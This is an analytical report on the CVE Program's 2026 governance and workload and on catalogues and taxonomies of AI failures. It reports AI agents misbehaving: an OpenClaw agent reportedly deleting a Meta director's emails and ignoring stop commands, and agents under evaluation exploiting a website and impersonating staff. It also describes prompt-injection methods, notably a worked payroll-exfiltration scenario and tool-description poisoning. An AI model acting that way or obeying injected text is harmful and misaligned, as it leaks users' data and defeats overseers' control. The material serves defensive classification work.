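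CVE also produces duplicates, but a CNA can reject one of the numbers, and the programme has an appeals process for disputes. Independent authorities can persuade each other but not overrule each other. O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, reports that many experts have criticised CVE as a single point of failure, but without a central authority, duplicates and disputes would be harder to resolve.

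The Foundation's approach would avoid this problem by keeping one list, and ENISA avoids it for now by using CVE numbers. Two members of the US House of Representatives tried to make the existing centre more secure.

### A law for the CVE Program

Moira Bergen, who leads cyber policy work for the Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee, said at a conference in early 2026 that the law allows CISA to run CVE but that CISA is "not specifically tasked with doing it". She said this makes it harder for Congress to hold the agency responsible. Representatives Delia Ramirez and George Whitesides, both Democrats, then proposed an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027. Congress has passed a defence authorisation act every year since 1961, so even an unrelated proposal has a good chance of becoming law if it gets into the bill.

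The table compares the amendment with the arrangements in mid-2026, as Beardsley describes them.

| Matter | Mid-2026 | Under the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Control | CISA pays, MITRE operates the programme, and the Board guides it and governs itself | CISA has legal authority over the programme, and a formal Board sets its direction |
| Size of the Board | 21 full members and three liaisons | No more than 15 members |
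| Membership | Many US software vendors, some researchers, no foreign governments | Up to seven permanent seats, for CISA, NIST and Top-Level Roots. The others rotate and may go to foreign officials, CNAs, academics and researchers |
| Appointments | CISA has no power to appoint members | CISA's director appoints the rotating members |
| Money | Year to year | Available until spent, with voluntary foreign contributions allowed |
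| Planning | CISA and NIST run separate enrichment programmes | CISA and NIST write a joint ten-year plan for CVE and the NVD |

The amendment limits the director's power. Before appointing anyone, the director must consider recommendations from Congress, the Secretary of Commerce, industry, academia and others. At least five of the first members must come from the old Board. About half of the first rotating members would serve three years and the rest five, so their terms would not all end at once. The director could remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance or breaking the Board's bylaws.

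These rules make it hard to dismiss a Board but do less to control who gets appointed. On a full Board, at least eight of the 15 seats would rotate, and CISA's director only has to consider the recommendations. By the time the five-year terms ended, CISA directors could have filled a majority of the Board twice.

The rule on money is also narrow. Federal agencies usually lose money they do not spend in time. The amendment would let CVE keep its money for later years, but only money that Congress had already provided. The rule would not have forced CISA to extend MITRE's contract in April 2025, when an internal review was holding up the decision. A legal duty to run the programme would have been more useful, because CISA could not then have let the contract lapse without finding another way to do the work.

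The joint plan addresses a different problem: the inspector general found that CISA and NIST were duplicating enrichment work. Nextgov/FCW reports that the amendment would also make enrichment part of CVE's formal mission and let the Board decide what information CVE records should include. The CVE Program originally refused to add severity ratings, so this would complete a large change in the list's purpose.

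### Beardsley's case for and against

Beardsley, who worked on vulnerability response at CISA until about the end of 2024 and has been on the CVE Board since 2017, finds "a lot to like" in the amendment. He wants the Board to have real authority over MITRE, so that it can make MITRE update the programme's website and can demand better descriptions and machine-readable data. At present the Board can give advice, but CISA controls the money.

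He also expects most current members, possibly including himself, to lose their seats, and thinks this would be healthy. This part of his case deserves some weight because he is arguing against his own interest.

Beardsley's main worry is that other countries might leave. CISA already has much influence, because it pays for everything and holds three of the 24 seats. But if the law made CVE openly a function of the US government, foreign governments might build their own systems, and the world could again have competing sets of numbers. But he also notes that other countries cooperate readily with NASA and with NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency.

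ENISA's response to the contract scare is more direct evidence. It sought a larger role in CVE and kept using CVE's numbers. The amendment could even strengthen its position, because ENISA wants to become a Top-Level Root, and those would have permanent seats. But ENISA made its choice while CVE was still formally a partnership with a self-governing Board. It might choose differently if CISA controlled the programme by law, and other governments might hesitate to help fund a Board that a US official had largely appointed.

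Beardsley also objects that the Board could become more political, and that the modernisation plan does not directly mention some of the programme's most pressing problems, including how to handle very large numbers of reports and how to preserve the web pages that CVE records cite. He doubts that these problems can wait for a ten-year plan. This is more a reason to improve the plan than to reject the law, since nothing in the amendment prevents CISA and NIST from dealing with the problems sooner.

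### CISA's warning about rigid rules

Cerkovnik and Carvalho discussed the proposal on 6 August 2026 at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Cerkovnik said that a law recognising CVE's importance would be "very helpful", but that one with too much detail about how to run the programme could become "very restrictive and difficult".

Her example was a new pilot that will let selected AI companies assign CVE numbers to flaws they find with their own models. CVE may need people with AI expertise in its leadership to run the pilot well, and strict rules about Board seats or new participants could make that harder. She did not claim that the amendment would block the pilot.

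The amendment's rotating seats could go to AI researchers, so the example does not show that its list of members is too narrow. The limit of 15 members is more likely to be a problem. If a full Board needed another kind of expert, it would have to wait for a free seat or ask Congress to change the law. Today the Board can add members, which is how it reached its present size.

Like any agency, CISA also has an interest in keeping its freedom. Its warning applies mainly to the rules about the Board. A shorter law could require CISA to run CVE, let it keep unspent money and leave the Board's membership to the bylaws. This would address Bergen's complaint and avoid most of the rigidity that Cerkovnik feared. Cerkovnik will not be at CISA for any further negotiations. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*, reported in October that she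 planned to start a new job in November.

### How the amendment missed its vote

Sources disagree about whether the House Rules Committee allowed members to offer the CVE amendment, number 812. Before the House debates a large bill, the committee writes a resolution, called a rule, that lists the amendments members may offer. Beardsley writes that the committee approved a rule on 29 June 2026 that included the CVE amendment, but Government Executive reports that the committee did not select it.

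Both could be right, because there were two rules. The House rejected the first by 198 votes to 224 on 30 June, according to the House Republican Cloakroom (2026), the office that keeps Republican members informed about votes. Republican leaders had tied the defence bill to a controversial bill on voting, and 14 Republicans joined the Democrats to defeat the rule, according to Breaking Defense's *House GOP defectors tank procedural vote to bring NDAA to floor* (2026). The dispute was not about CVE.

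In July the House Rules Committee wrote a second rule, which again allowed only the amendments on its list. House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* describes amendments numbered up to 320, and the CVE proposal is not among them. The page skips number 43, so this isn't conclusive, but it is consistent with Government Executive's report that the proposal never reached a vote. The House passed the defence bill without it on 22 July.

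The Senate committee's version did not mention CVE either, according to Beardsley. The proposal could therefore become law through this bill only if senators added it during their own debate or negotiators added it when combining the two versions. In early August, the trade association ASA did not expect the Senate to take up its bill until some time after the summer recess (*FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026).

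CISA can change much of the programme without a new law. In September 2026 it published a white paper on a "Quality Era" for CVE. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) connects the white paper to the surge in CVE records.

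## 2026: record volumes and the move to selective analysis

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws on its own. Hendrix and Faler (2026) write in *Bugmageddon?* that AI systems have since been finding flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them. The surge of 2026 is in flaws found by AI, which need not be flaws in AI systems. One of their examples is a flaw in Java, an ordinary programming language. By contrast, JFrog's researchers found CVE-2025-6514 in a tool for AI applications.

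Submissions to the NVD were already rising before Mythos. They grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST reported that submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. In February the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, forecast 59,427 new CVE records for the year, according to SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026). Its 90% range was 30,012 to 117,673.

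*CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the CVE Program had published more than 67,000 records by 18 September, and that the website CVEForecast.org projected 96,000 by the end of the year. The total passed that projection by mid-November. The security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 records on 13 November, while the tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). CVE.ICU's count for the whole of 2025 was 48,150.

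These figures imply about 30,000 new records in eight weeks, or more than 500 a day, compared with about ten a day when the NVD opened. If the autumn pace continues, 2026 will end with more than 120,000 records, above the top of FIRST's range.

### How much of the rise is due to AI?

The first months of the year don't show much of an AI effect. In *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, Gamblin (2026) found 46% more records than forecast from January to April, and traced almost all of the excess to two organisations that had greatly increased their output. He used a forecast of 43,757 records for the year, which he attributed to FIRST. His figures work out at about 5,000 records a month, which is roughly on schedule for the median forecast that SecureWorld reports.

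The big increase came later, and its timing fits the arrival of stronger AI models. Google's threat researchers counted 5,045 disclosures in January and more than 10,000 in each of July and August (Greig 2026, *Google*). Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its July monthly update, and O'Flaherty links to a report that the October update fixed 1,411, more than a quarter of the whole industry's January total.

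Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register that AI-assisted searching was behind "a majority of what we're seeing". By 9 November, his company had credited only 442 records to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, but many other researchers and companies also search code with AI tools. Bressers's figure is an expert's judgement, not a count. Breakdowns by reporting organisation, such as Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*, don't show how the flaws were found. AI probably accounts for most of the growth since April, but the exact share is unknown.

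Attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws, according to VulnCheck, which says the share has remained stable. If that share holds, doubling the number of flaws also doubles the number exploited. CISA added 324 flaws to its KEV Catalog in 2026 up to 27 November, 45% more than the 2025 count in KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026).

Google's researchers thought that attackers were mostly turning published flaws into working attacks more quickly, perhaps by using AI to compare software before and after a fix. This makes late analysis more harmful, because people have less time to patch a published flaw before attackers can exploit it.

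### What NIST still analyses

On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every CVE record. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told the VulnCon conference that day that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). Every new record still appears in the NVD, but NIST now schedules enrichment only for flaws that meet at least one of three criteria. The table applies these criteria to AI agents and the tools they use.

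| Criterion | Where an AI agent or tool falls |
|---|---|
| The flaw is in the KEV Catalog | Qualifies only after attackers have exploited the flaw and CISA has listed it |
| The federal government uses the software | A coding agent that agencies use qualifies. A start-up's agent with only private customers does not |
| The software is "critical" under Executive Order 14028, a 2021 order on cybersecurity | An agent that runs commands with high privileges probably qualifies. A chatbot that only returns text probably does not |

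NIST also gave itself one business day to analyse exploited flaws after CISA lists them, where it previously had no deadline. It moved all backlogged records from before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, and may return to them under the new criteria "as resources allow". Users can email NIST to ask it to analyse any record, but NIST doesn't guarantee when it will do so.

At its 2025 pace of nearly 42,000 records a year, NIST would have analysed about 36,500 by 13 November 2026, leaving roughly 64,000 of the records VulnCheck had counted by then unanalysed. The year's 324 additions to the KEV Catalog are equal to only about 0.3% of new records, so the actual number left out depends almost entirely on what NIST counts as federal or critical software.

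The definition of critical software is broad. A program can qualify if one of its components runs with elevated privileges, has direct access to networks or computing resources, controls access to data or industrial equipment, or performs a function critical to trust. mcp-remote seems to qualify because it connects a user's computer to remote servers. But a very large number of other programs would qualify too, and covering them all would hardly reduce NIST's workload. If NIST reads the definition more narrowly, small open-source connectors like mcp-remote could easily fall outside it.

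CVE-2025-6514 is also one of the old records that NIST may or may not revisit. The criteria include past attacks but not forecasts, so a flaw that forecasters consider very likely to be exploited, like this one, can stay in the queue until someone exploits it.

CNAs and CISA can fill some of the gaps, but CISA no longer writes product statements. Scanners that depend on CPE names will therefore miss many of the unscheduled flaws unless their makers find the product data elsewhere.

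Just Security's *NIST Can't Keep Up. The Whole Digital Ecosystem Will Soon Feel It* (2026) argues that the new policy creates a two-tier system, in which large companies can buy the missing analysis from commercial suppliers but a rural hospital or a school often can't. It compares focusing on exploited flaws to calling in a lifeguard after someone has drowned. The comparison is a little unfair to NIST, since the other two criteria cover flaws that nobody has attacked yet. The point about small organisations is stronger, because they may depend on products that are neither federal nor critical.

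The article calls for Congress to fund analysis of every flaw, with several times as many analysts and tens of millions of dollars more a year. If the article's figure of 21 analysts is right, each enriched about 2,000 records in 2025, so 120,000 records would need roughly 60 analysts. A national government could afford that, but the number of records more than doubled in a year, so a budget that was sufficient in January could be far too small by December.

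### NIST's plans for automation

NIST is looking to AI for some of the extra capacity. In August 2026 it published a request for information on modernising the NVD, with comments due by 13 October. According to CyberScoop, NIST wrote in the request that the "inadequacies of traditional vulnerability management approaches" are increasingly apparent. Traditional here means scanning systems at intervals, ranking flaws once and repairing them by hand. NIST wants to move towards continuous, automated work.

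According to ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026), NIST asked whether today's vulnerability identifiers, product names and severity scores are good enough for an environment driven by AI. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek responded in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* by proposing four structural changes to rebuild the wider CVE system, which suggests they did not think better tools at NIST would be enough.

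NIST had already started on some of the work. *Shaping the NVD for the Future* describes V-etalon, an AI tool to help enrich records, which NIST plans to release on GitHub. NIST is also revising the CPE naming scheme, partly to describe hardware better. In September it held a webinar on using AI agents to enrich NVD records. According to the announcement, NIST's *ITL AI Webinar* (2026), the webinar would cover early results and the problems that came up.

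Automation could save the most time on product statements, the slowest part of enrichment. It may be less suited to severity scoring, because the inspector general's trial with an AI model produced inconsistent results. An AI system could still score every record quickly and cheaply, but users would need some way to tell which scores to trust.

### CISA's "Quality Era"

NIST now analyses a smaller share of records, so users depend more on the information CNAs first supply. In September 2026 CISA published *CVE Program: Establishing a Quality Era Framework*, a white paper on improving the programme after what it calls a "Growth Era". CISA argues that faster reporting helps defenders if records are complete and timely, but otherwise exposes weak processes.

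The paper has four areas of change. The table lists them with possible measures of progress, as Mascellino summarises them.

| Area | Possible measures |
|---|---|
| Governance of the programme | Speed of decisions, conflicts of interest found and resolved |
| Participation | Number and diversity of active CNAs |
| Data infrastructure | How reliably the systems run and respond |
| Content of records | Share of records that meet set criteria, how often they need correction |

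CISA set no targets or deadlines for any of these. It also did not say which criteria a good record has to meet, so a CNA that reads the paper won't learn exactly what to do differently.

Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on product identifiers at OWASP, a software security organisation, told Starks that he supported everything in the paper, along with "the flag, motherhood and apple pie". But he complained that nothing in it would fix what he considers CVE's main problem, the large and growing share of new records with no machine-readable software identifier. Alrich has an interest in the issue, since his group is developing such identifiers for commercial software. The problem is still real, because nobody is going to match 500 records a day to installed products by hand.

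Caitlin Condon, now at VulnCheck, objected that many of the measures "can be measured today, but simply aren't shared publicly". She wanted CISA to publish them and explain why it had chosen them. Without figures for 2026, outsiders will have no baseline for judging whether records improve in 2027. She also thought CISA and the CVE Program were well placed to write and enforce a standard for records.

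The CVE Program's Consumer Working Group has begun some of this work. Its draft *CVE Data Quality Assessment Framework* lists, for each task that people use CVE records for, the information they need, how that information can be wrong or missing, and a measure that a computer can calculate. This is more useful than a general call for quality, because a record can be good enough for counting flaws but useless for finding them on a network.

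CNAs will struggle to write better records while the number of flaws is doubling. A small open-source project that receives fifty AI-generated reports has to check them all, write the fixes and then complete the records. If CISA enforces a strict standard, some projects may publish fewer records, but without enforcement the records will probably still have gaps.

### Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse for software flaws, is meant to address flaws before attackers learn of them. President Trump ordered its creation on 2 June 2026, and the White House launched it on 14 July. It is based in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Open-source software providers and companies that run critical infrastructure also take part.

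The law firm Steptoe (2026) describes the tasks in the executive order, which amount to this process:

1. Participants coordinate their scans, so that they don't all search the same software.
2. The clearinghouse finds flaws and checks that they are real.
3. It decides which flaws need fixing first.
4. It coordinates the fixes and the distribution of patches.

The first two steps could save a lot of work. If five banks each use an AI model to scan the same open-source library, its maintainers may get five reports of one flaw, plus several of flaws that don't exist. A clearinghouse could send them a single checked report.

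The White House (2026) promised much more, including a system to receive and patch flaws "at a speed and scale never seen before". The Next Web's *The White House’s Gold Eagle wants to patch cyber flaws* found that the launch used a lot of wartime language but gave little detail on how the system works. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported in August that experts considered the government's promises overblown, although they thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

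That seems fair. The clearinghouse can rank flaws, but somebody who understands the software still has to write each fix, and every user has to install it. This work takes people as well as models. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found, according to Hendrix and Faler. A central store of unfixed flaws would also be an attractive target for foreign intelligence services.

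The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun to take in and rank flaws, but did not say how many the programme had received or helped to fix, or how these flaws would get CVE numbers. Organisations outside the programme may not realise that they need a fix if it is released without a CVE record. But giving every flaw a record would add to the number of records that NIST has no time to analyse.

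## 2020 to 2026: databases and taxonomies of AI failures

CVE could put off classifying flaws in 1999 because its founders roughly agreed on what they were counting. The organisations that began to catalogue AI failures in 2020 had no such agreement. Some collect events, some methods of attack, and others test results or types of mistake. Adding up their totals therefore makes no sense, and a failure described at length in one collection may not fit in another.

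### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, records "harms or near harms realized in the real world" by AI systems in use. A non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, runs it. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and an editor decides whether it describes a new incident or belongs to an existing one. By mid-November 2026 the numbering had reached 1828. In incident 1828, agents that Trajectory Labs, a safety-testing company, was evaluating tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated staff.

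Work on the AI Incident Database depends on very few people. Its *About* page lists two incident editors and credits one of them, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, while the next named contributor has 93.

Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 148 incidents added from May to July 2026, including 11 in a group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. At least 15 of the 148 are about Kosovo, because fake election videos there led him to search back through the local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

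Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incident reports rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, which may reflect more harm, more journalists writing about AI, or both. The OECD's monitor, which draws on news articles, lists about 18,935 incidents and hazards, ten times as many as the edited database. The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

Press reports are good evidence that something went wrong, but they rarely give a version number or the steps to reproduce the failure. Incident 1542 is typical. In February 2026 an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework launched the month before, reportedly tried to delete the emails of an alignment director at Meta and ignored commands to stop. Another OpenClaw user would want to know which settings made this possible.

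### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS catalogues what attackers do to AI systems. Microsoft, MITRE and 11 other organisations published its predecessor, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, in 2020, and MITRE relaunched it as ATLAS in 2021. ATLAS copies the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of ordinary intrusion methods, which is organised into tactics and techniques. A tactic is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as getting into a system or taking data out of it, and a technique is a way to achieve that goal. Its case studies show which techniques an attacker used and in what order.

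ATLAS launched with 30 techniques and 13 case studies, according to MITRE (2021). MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and 33 case studies for September 2025, and CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* lists about 101 and 57 for May 2026. ATLAS therefore gained about as many techniques in the eight months between those two counts as in the previous four years. Much of the new material concerns agents.

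Outsiders can submit techniques, case studies and defences to ATLAS, and MITRE now publishes updates monthly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) credits 16 companies for their contributions, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and several banks. MITRE also investigates some cases itself. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how MITRE staff mapped OpenClaw incidents to ATLAS and looked for the techniques that attackers could not do without.

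An ATLAS case study can describe a security exercise rather than a criminal attack. CyberDefenders, a training company, describes the case studies as real attacks on real systems, and its first example is a 2020 exercise by Microsoft's red team, whose job is to attack the company's own products. The team queried an internal model until it could build a working copy, found inputs that the copy mishandled, and used them to make the original approve cloud resources it should have refused. The exercise is evidence that the method works, but not that anyone has used it to do harm. Since September 2025, MITRE has graded each technique by the evidence for it, and the grade "feasible" means that the technique has worked in research.

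A technique has no affected version or fix, so a patching team can't use ATLAS the way it uses CVE. The case of the agent that deleted emails also doesn't fit naturally in ATLAS, because nobody was attacking the agent.

### AVID and its 2026 rebuild

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) belongs to another non-profit, the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. It set out to cover accidents as well as attacks, with details down to the specific model or dataset, and started with 13 "vulnerabilities" and 5 "reports".

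In AVID, a report is one concrete occurrence, with evidence, and a vulnerability is a failure mode that keeps recurring. An AVID vulnerability is therefore closer to a CWE weakness than to a CVE vulnerability. For example, report AVID-2026-R0010 describes a path traversal flaw, which lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder, in the program DB-GPT. The CVE Program lists the same flaw as a vulnerability, CVE-2024-10830.

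In March 2026 AVID rebuilt the database. Majumdar, in *What's New in AVID*, explains that it now covers only general-purpose AI, meaning models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, the tools for building on them, and the resulting applications and agents. Older records remain as "legacy" entries. The release added 277 reports from four kinds of source:

- CVE records for software that AI systems depend on
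- CVE records for OpenClaw
- results from automated tests and jailbreak scans (a jailbreak is a request worded to make a model break its rules)
- failures reported by Wiz, The Browser Company and Mindgard

The numbering in AVID's *Database* has since passed 320. At least 93 of the reports are about flaws that already had CVE numbers, 34 of them in OpenClaw. One is about a flaw in Microsoft accounts, which suggests that the import also brings in flaws that have little to do with AI. Another 88 come from running one scanner, garak, on one model, Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, and would be a single entry if AVID had filed one report per model instead of one per test. The total therefore depends heavily on how many tests people run and how they file the results.

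AVID grades its evidence with four labels. An "issue" rests on one example or a handful, an "advisory" rests on several incidents, and a "measurement" rests on data and a metric. A "detection" is a measurement that crosses a critical threshold or passes a statistical test. These labels help readers tell anecdotes from experiments, which a count alone would not.

#### No new vulnerabilities

AVID has temporarily stopped adding vulnerabilities. Majumdar explains that the field has not agreed on a definition of an AI vulnerability, and that AVID wants to work with other organisations on a standard one before it publishes more.

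CWE grew out of thousands of CVE entries, so there is good precedent for collecting cases before sorting them. But CVE's editors decided from the start when two reports described the same flaw, and AVID has put off that decision as well as the sorting. More than 60 of its new reports describe jailbreaks, with names like "Haiku of Love" and "Hex Recipe Book". These might all be different failures or variants of a few, so a developer can't tell from the list how many separate defences to build.

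Still, AVID's pause is probably better than grouping the jailbreaks by guesswork. Other people would have started citing the groups, and every later correction would have broken somebody's references. But if the pause lasts for years, somebody will have to go back and sort a much longer list.

#### A library of taxonomies

AVID used to classify every record under its own taxonomy, which sorts failures by effect (security, ethics or performance) and by six stages of development, from business understanding to deployment. That taxonomy is now one of several in AVID's *Taxonomy Library*. An organisation can add its own taxonomy in MISP format, a standard way of sharing taxonomies between programs, and apply it to the same records. Majumdar argues that a security team, a policy team and an engineer need different headings, and that none should have to use the others'.

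AVID has also automated some of the form-filling that nearly all its early contributors disliked. An AI agent can now read a single web page and draft a structured report from it.

### Failure modes in agents

In 2019, Microsoft's red team published a list of failure modes in traditional AI systems, and in April 2025 it published a taxonomy for agents. According to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), the team listed failures it had found in Microsoft's own agents, had other groups in the company check the list, and interviewed outside developers. The whitepaper, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems Whitepaper*, calls this method a failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering technique for working out how each part of a system could fail and what would follow.

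The taxonomy classifies each failure mode as security or safety, and as "novel" or "existing". Security failures damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, while safety failures harm users or society, for example by giving some users worse service than others. Novel failures occur only in agents, for example in the messages between them. Existing failures also occur in other AI systems but matter more in agents.

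Fourteen months later the team added seven failure modes, which Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) describes:

- **Supply chain compromise.** A plugin, prompt template or tool description brings hostile instructions into the agent.
- **Goal hijacking.** Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent to another goal.
- **Inter-agent trust escalation.** One agent claims permissions it lacks, and another grants them without checking.
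- **Visual attack.** An agent that works through a screen reads instructions that a person would not notice.
- **Session context contamination.** Data planted early in a session distorts the agent's later decisions.
- **MCP and plugin abuse.** An attacker exploits the trust built into these connections, for example by poisoning a tool's description.
- **Capability disclosure.** The agent reveals details of its tools or instructions that help an attacker.

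The first version of the list was mostly a forecast. Microsoft revised it after a year of attacks on working agents, which the company says confirmed some predictions and disproved others. Getting past the human approval step was the failure the team exploited most consistently. But Microsoft's post gives frequencies only in words such as "high" and "very high", so outsiders can't compare them with their own results.

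The categories also overlap. A poisoned tool description on an MCP server fits both supply chain compromise and MCP abuse. This does little harm in a checklist for designers, because they will just think about the problem twice. But in a catalogue, two people could correctly file the same case under different headings.

OWASP, the software security organisation, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Experts chose the entries, which are numbered ASI01 to ASI10 and cover broad risks such as agent goal hijack, tool misuse and rogue agents. The list will have ten entries however many kinds of failure people discover, so it suits training and planning better than record-keeping.

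### Why teams of agents fail

Agents also fail without any help from an attacker. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Cemri and colleagues, studied systems in which several agents work together. The unit here is a trace, the full log of one attempt at a task. The researchers built their taxonomy, known as MAST, from 150 traces and then applied it to a set of more than 1,600 from seven popular frameworks. It has 14 failure modes in three categories, which *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) defines roughly as follows:

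| Category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| System design issues | An agent violates its task or role, or has no clear condition for stopping |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Agents ignore each other, restart the conversation or drift off the task |
| Task verification | Nobody checks the result, or the check is wrong |

Cemri and colleagues also tested whether different people would apply the labels in the same way, which few of the other schemes can show. They measured agreement with kappa, which allows for lucky matches:

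kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The human experts reached 0.88, which is high. The researchers also had a language model label traces. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reports that the model matched the experts with 94% accuracy but a kappa of only 0.77. If 94% is the observed agreement, a kappa of 0.77 implies chance agreement of about 74%. This is plausible because most failure modes are absent from most traces, and two annotators who usually answer "no" will often agree by chance.

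Other tests of AI annotators are less encouraging. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave three more models the same answers and definitions of failure, and the models disagreed about the more specific causes.

MAST also fits some agents better than others. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that belong to different owners and keep private information. Some of their failures had no equivalent in MAST, for instance when the others overlooked an agent with a useful skill. Three of MAST's failure modes, such as losing the conversation history, require a shared process and did not arise.

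### Weakness types for prompts and model output

MITRE has added AI weaknesses to CWE instead of starting a separate list. The two entries that matter most for agents date from 2024. CWE-1426 covers failing to check a generative model's output before using it, and CWE-1427 covers prompts that don't separate the developer's instructions from outside text clearly enough for the model to distinguish them. In 2025 MITRE added CWE-1434, which covers insecure settings for how a model generates output.

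CWE-1427 belongs to the same injection class as CWE-78, the mistake in mcp-remote, because in both cases outside text is treated as a command. A programmer can fix CWE-78 by marking special characters so that the operating system treats them as plain data. Language models have no equally dependable marker, because they process instructions and data as one stream of text. The mistake is therefore described correctly in the CWE-1427 entry, but the entry has no complete fix for it.

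In *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software*, Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli (2024) argue that CWE can't capture weaknesses that come from training data or a model's behaviour. They propose a separate "AI-CWE" with four classes: poor validation, poor filtering of data, learning algorithms that crafted inputs can mislead, and weak privacy safeguards. Their sample entry, AI-CWE-100, covers small changes to input data that mislead a model.

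They are right that a biased dataset is a poor fit for a list of programming mistakes. But the four classes are as broad as the headings that MITRE found too vague in 2005, and they are based on few cases. A separate list would also divide ordinary mistakes in AI products, such as the flaw in DB-GPT, from identical mistakes in other software. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026) argues, more practically, that the field needs clear criteria for fitting AI weaknesses into the existing frameworks.

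### One failure under seven schemes

Suppose an office worker asks an agent to summarise a supplier's web page. The page contains instructions, invisible to a human reader, to open the payroll file and send it to an outside address. The agent follows them and then delivers a good summary. The table shows how each scheme could record this incident.

| Scheme | Likely entry | What the entry leaves out |
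|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | One incident: a company's payroll data leaked | Often the technical cause, if the press did not report it |
| ATLAS | Two techniques: indirect prompt injection, then exfiltration through the agent's tools | The product, its version and any fix |
| AVID | A report of type "issue", under security | Whether this is the same failure as in other reports |
| Microsoft | Cross-domain prompt injection, possibly also goal hijacking | The product and the harm done |
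| OWASP | Agent goal hijack, possibly also tool misuse | The route the attacker used |
| MAST | Disobeying the task specification, at best | The attacker and the leak |
| CWE | CWE-1427, possibly also CWE-1426 | The attacker's route and the harm done |

The security schemes agree on the main point, that outside text took control of the agent. ATLAS's "indirect prompt injection" and Microsoft's "cross-domain prompt injection" mean nearly the same thing.

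The taxonomies differ more in how many failures they count. ATLAS requires two entries because the attacker took two steps. In Microsoft's taxonomy, the count depends on the wording of the hidden text. "To complete the summary, attach the payroll file" is goal hijacking because it is presented as part of the task, while "ignore your instructions" probably isn't. The count is debatable even in CWE, since MITRE warns in its notes on CWE-1427 that trusting a third-party source may be a different weakness from building the prompt badly. An engineer could also blame the permissions that let a summarising agent open payroll files.

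MAST might miss this case, because *Ask Your Advisor* applied it only to failed attempts and this agent finished its task. A researcher who scored the agent on its summary would count the attempt as a success and never look for the leak.

Translating between schemes loses further information. If six of ten leaks came from hidden text on web pages and four from users typing hostile requests, ATLAS would separate the two routes, but all ten could be labelled CWE-1427. A company deciding whether to restrict its agents' web browsing needs that split and couldn't recover it from the CWE labels alone. Translating into MAST loses even more, because its category for disobeying the task also covers innocent mistakes.

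### One taxonomy or many?

A single taxonomy would let people compare figures from different databases. It would also save them from translating between every pair of schemes, as CVE's shared names did for flaws. But unlike a CVE number, which only identifies a flaw, a category replaces the details of a case with a heading, and the right heading depends on what the reader wants to know.

It is also too early to choose one taxonomy as the standard. Microsoft added seven categories to its taxonomy after 14 months, and the number of techniques in ATLAS has more than tripled since 2021. A standard fixed in 2024 would have covered little about MCP servers or agents that operate computers through the screen.

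AVID therefore seems right to keep the evidence in one place and let each group apply its own scheme. Nobody has to translate one label into another if they can go back to the case itself. But somebody has to classify every case several times. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to do this, sorting the AI Incident Database's reports under five taxonomies. Its staff did not yet know whether the models were consistent enough, so they compared eight of them with two expert reviewers. Given *MAESTRO*'s results, people should check a sample by hand before relying on the finer categories.

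The approach also needs a shared identifier for each case, and only some cases have one. Microsoft's 2026 post mentions CVE-2026-25253, a flaw that lets an attacker run commands through OpenClaw after one click. AVID lists the same flaw as R0217 and gives the CVE number, so a reader can easily match it to the post. AVID's report R0251, "Data exfiltration via prompt injection", is much closer to the payroll case, but its listing shows no CVE number. If the same failure also appears in ATLAS or the AI Incident Database, a reader has to find the match by comparing descriptions.

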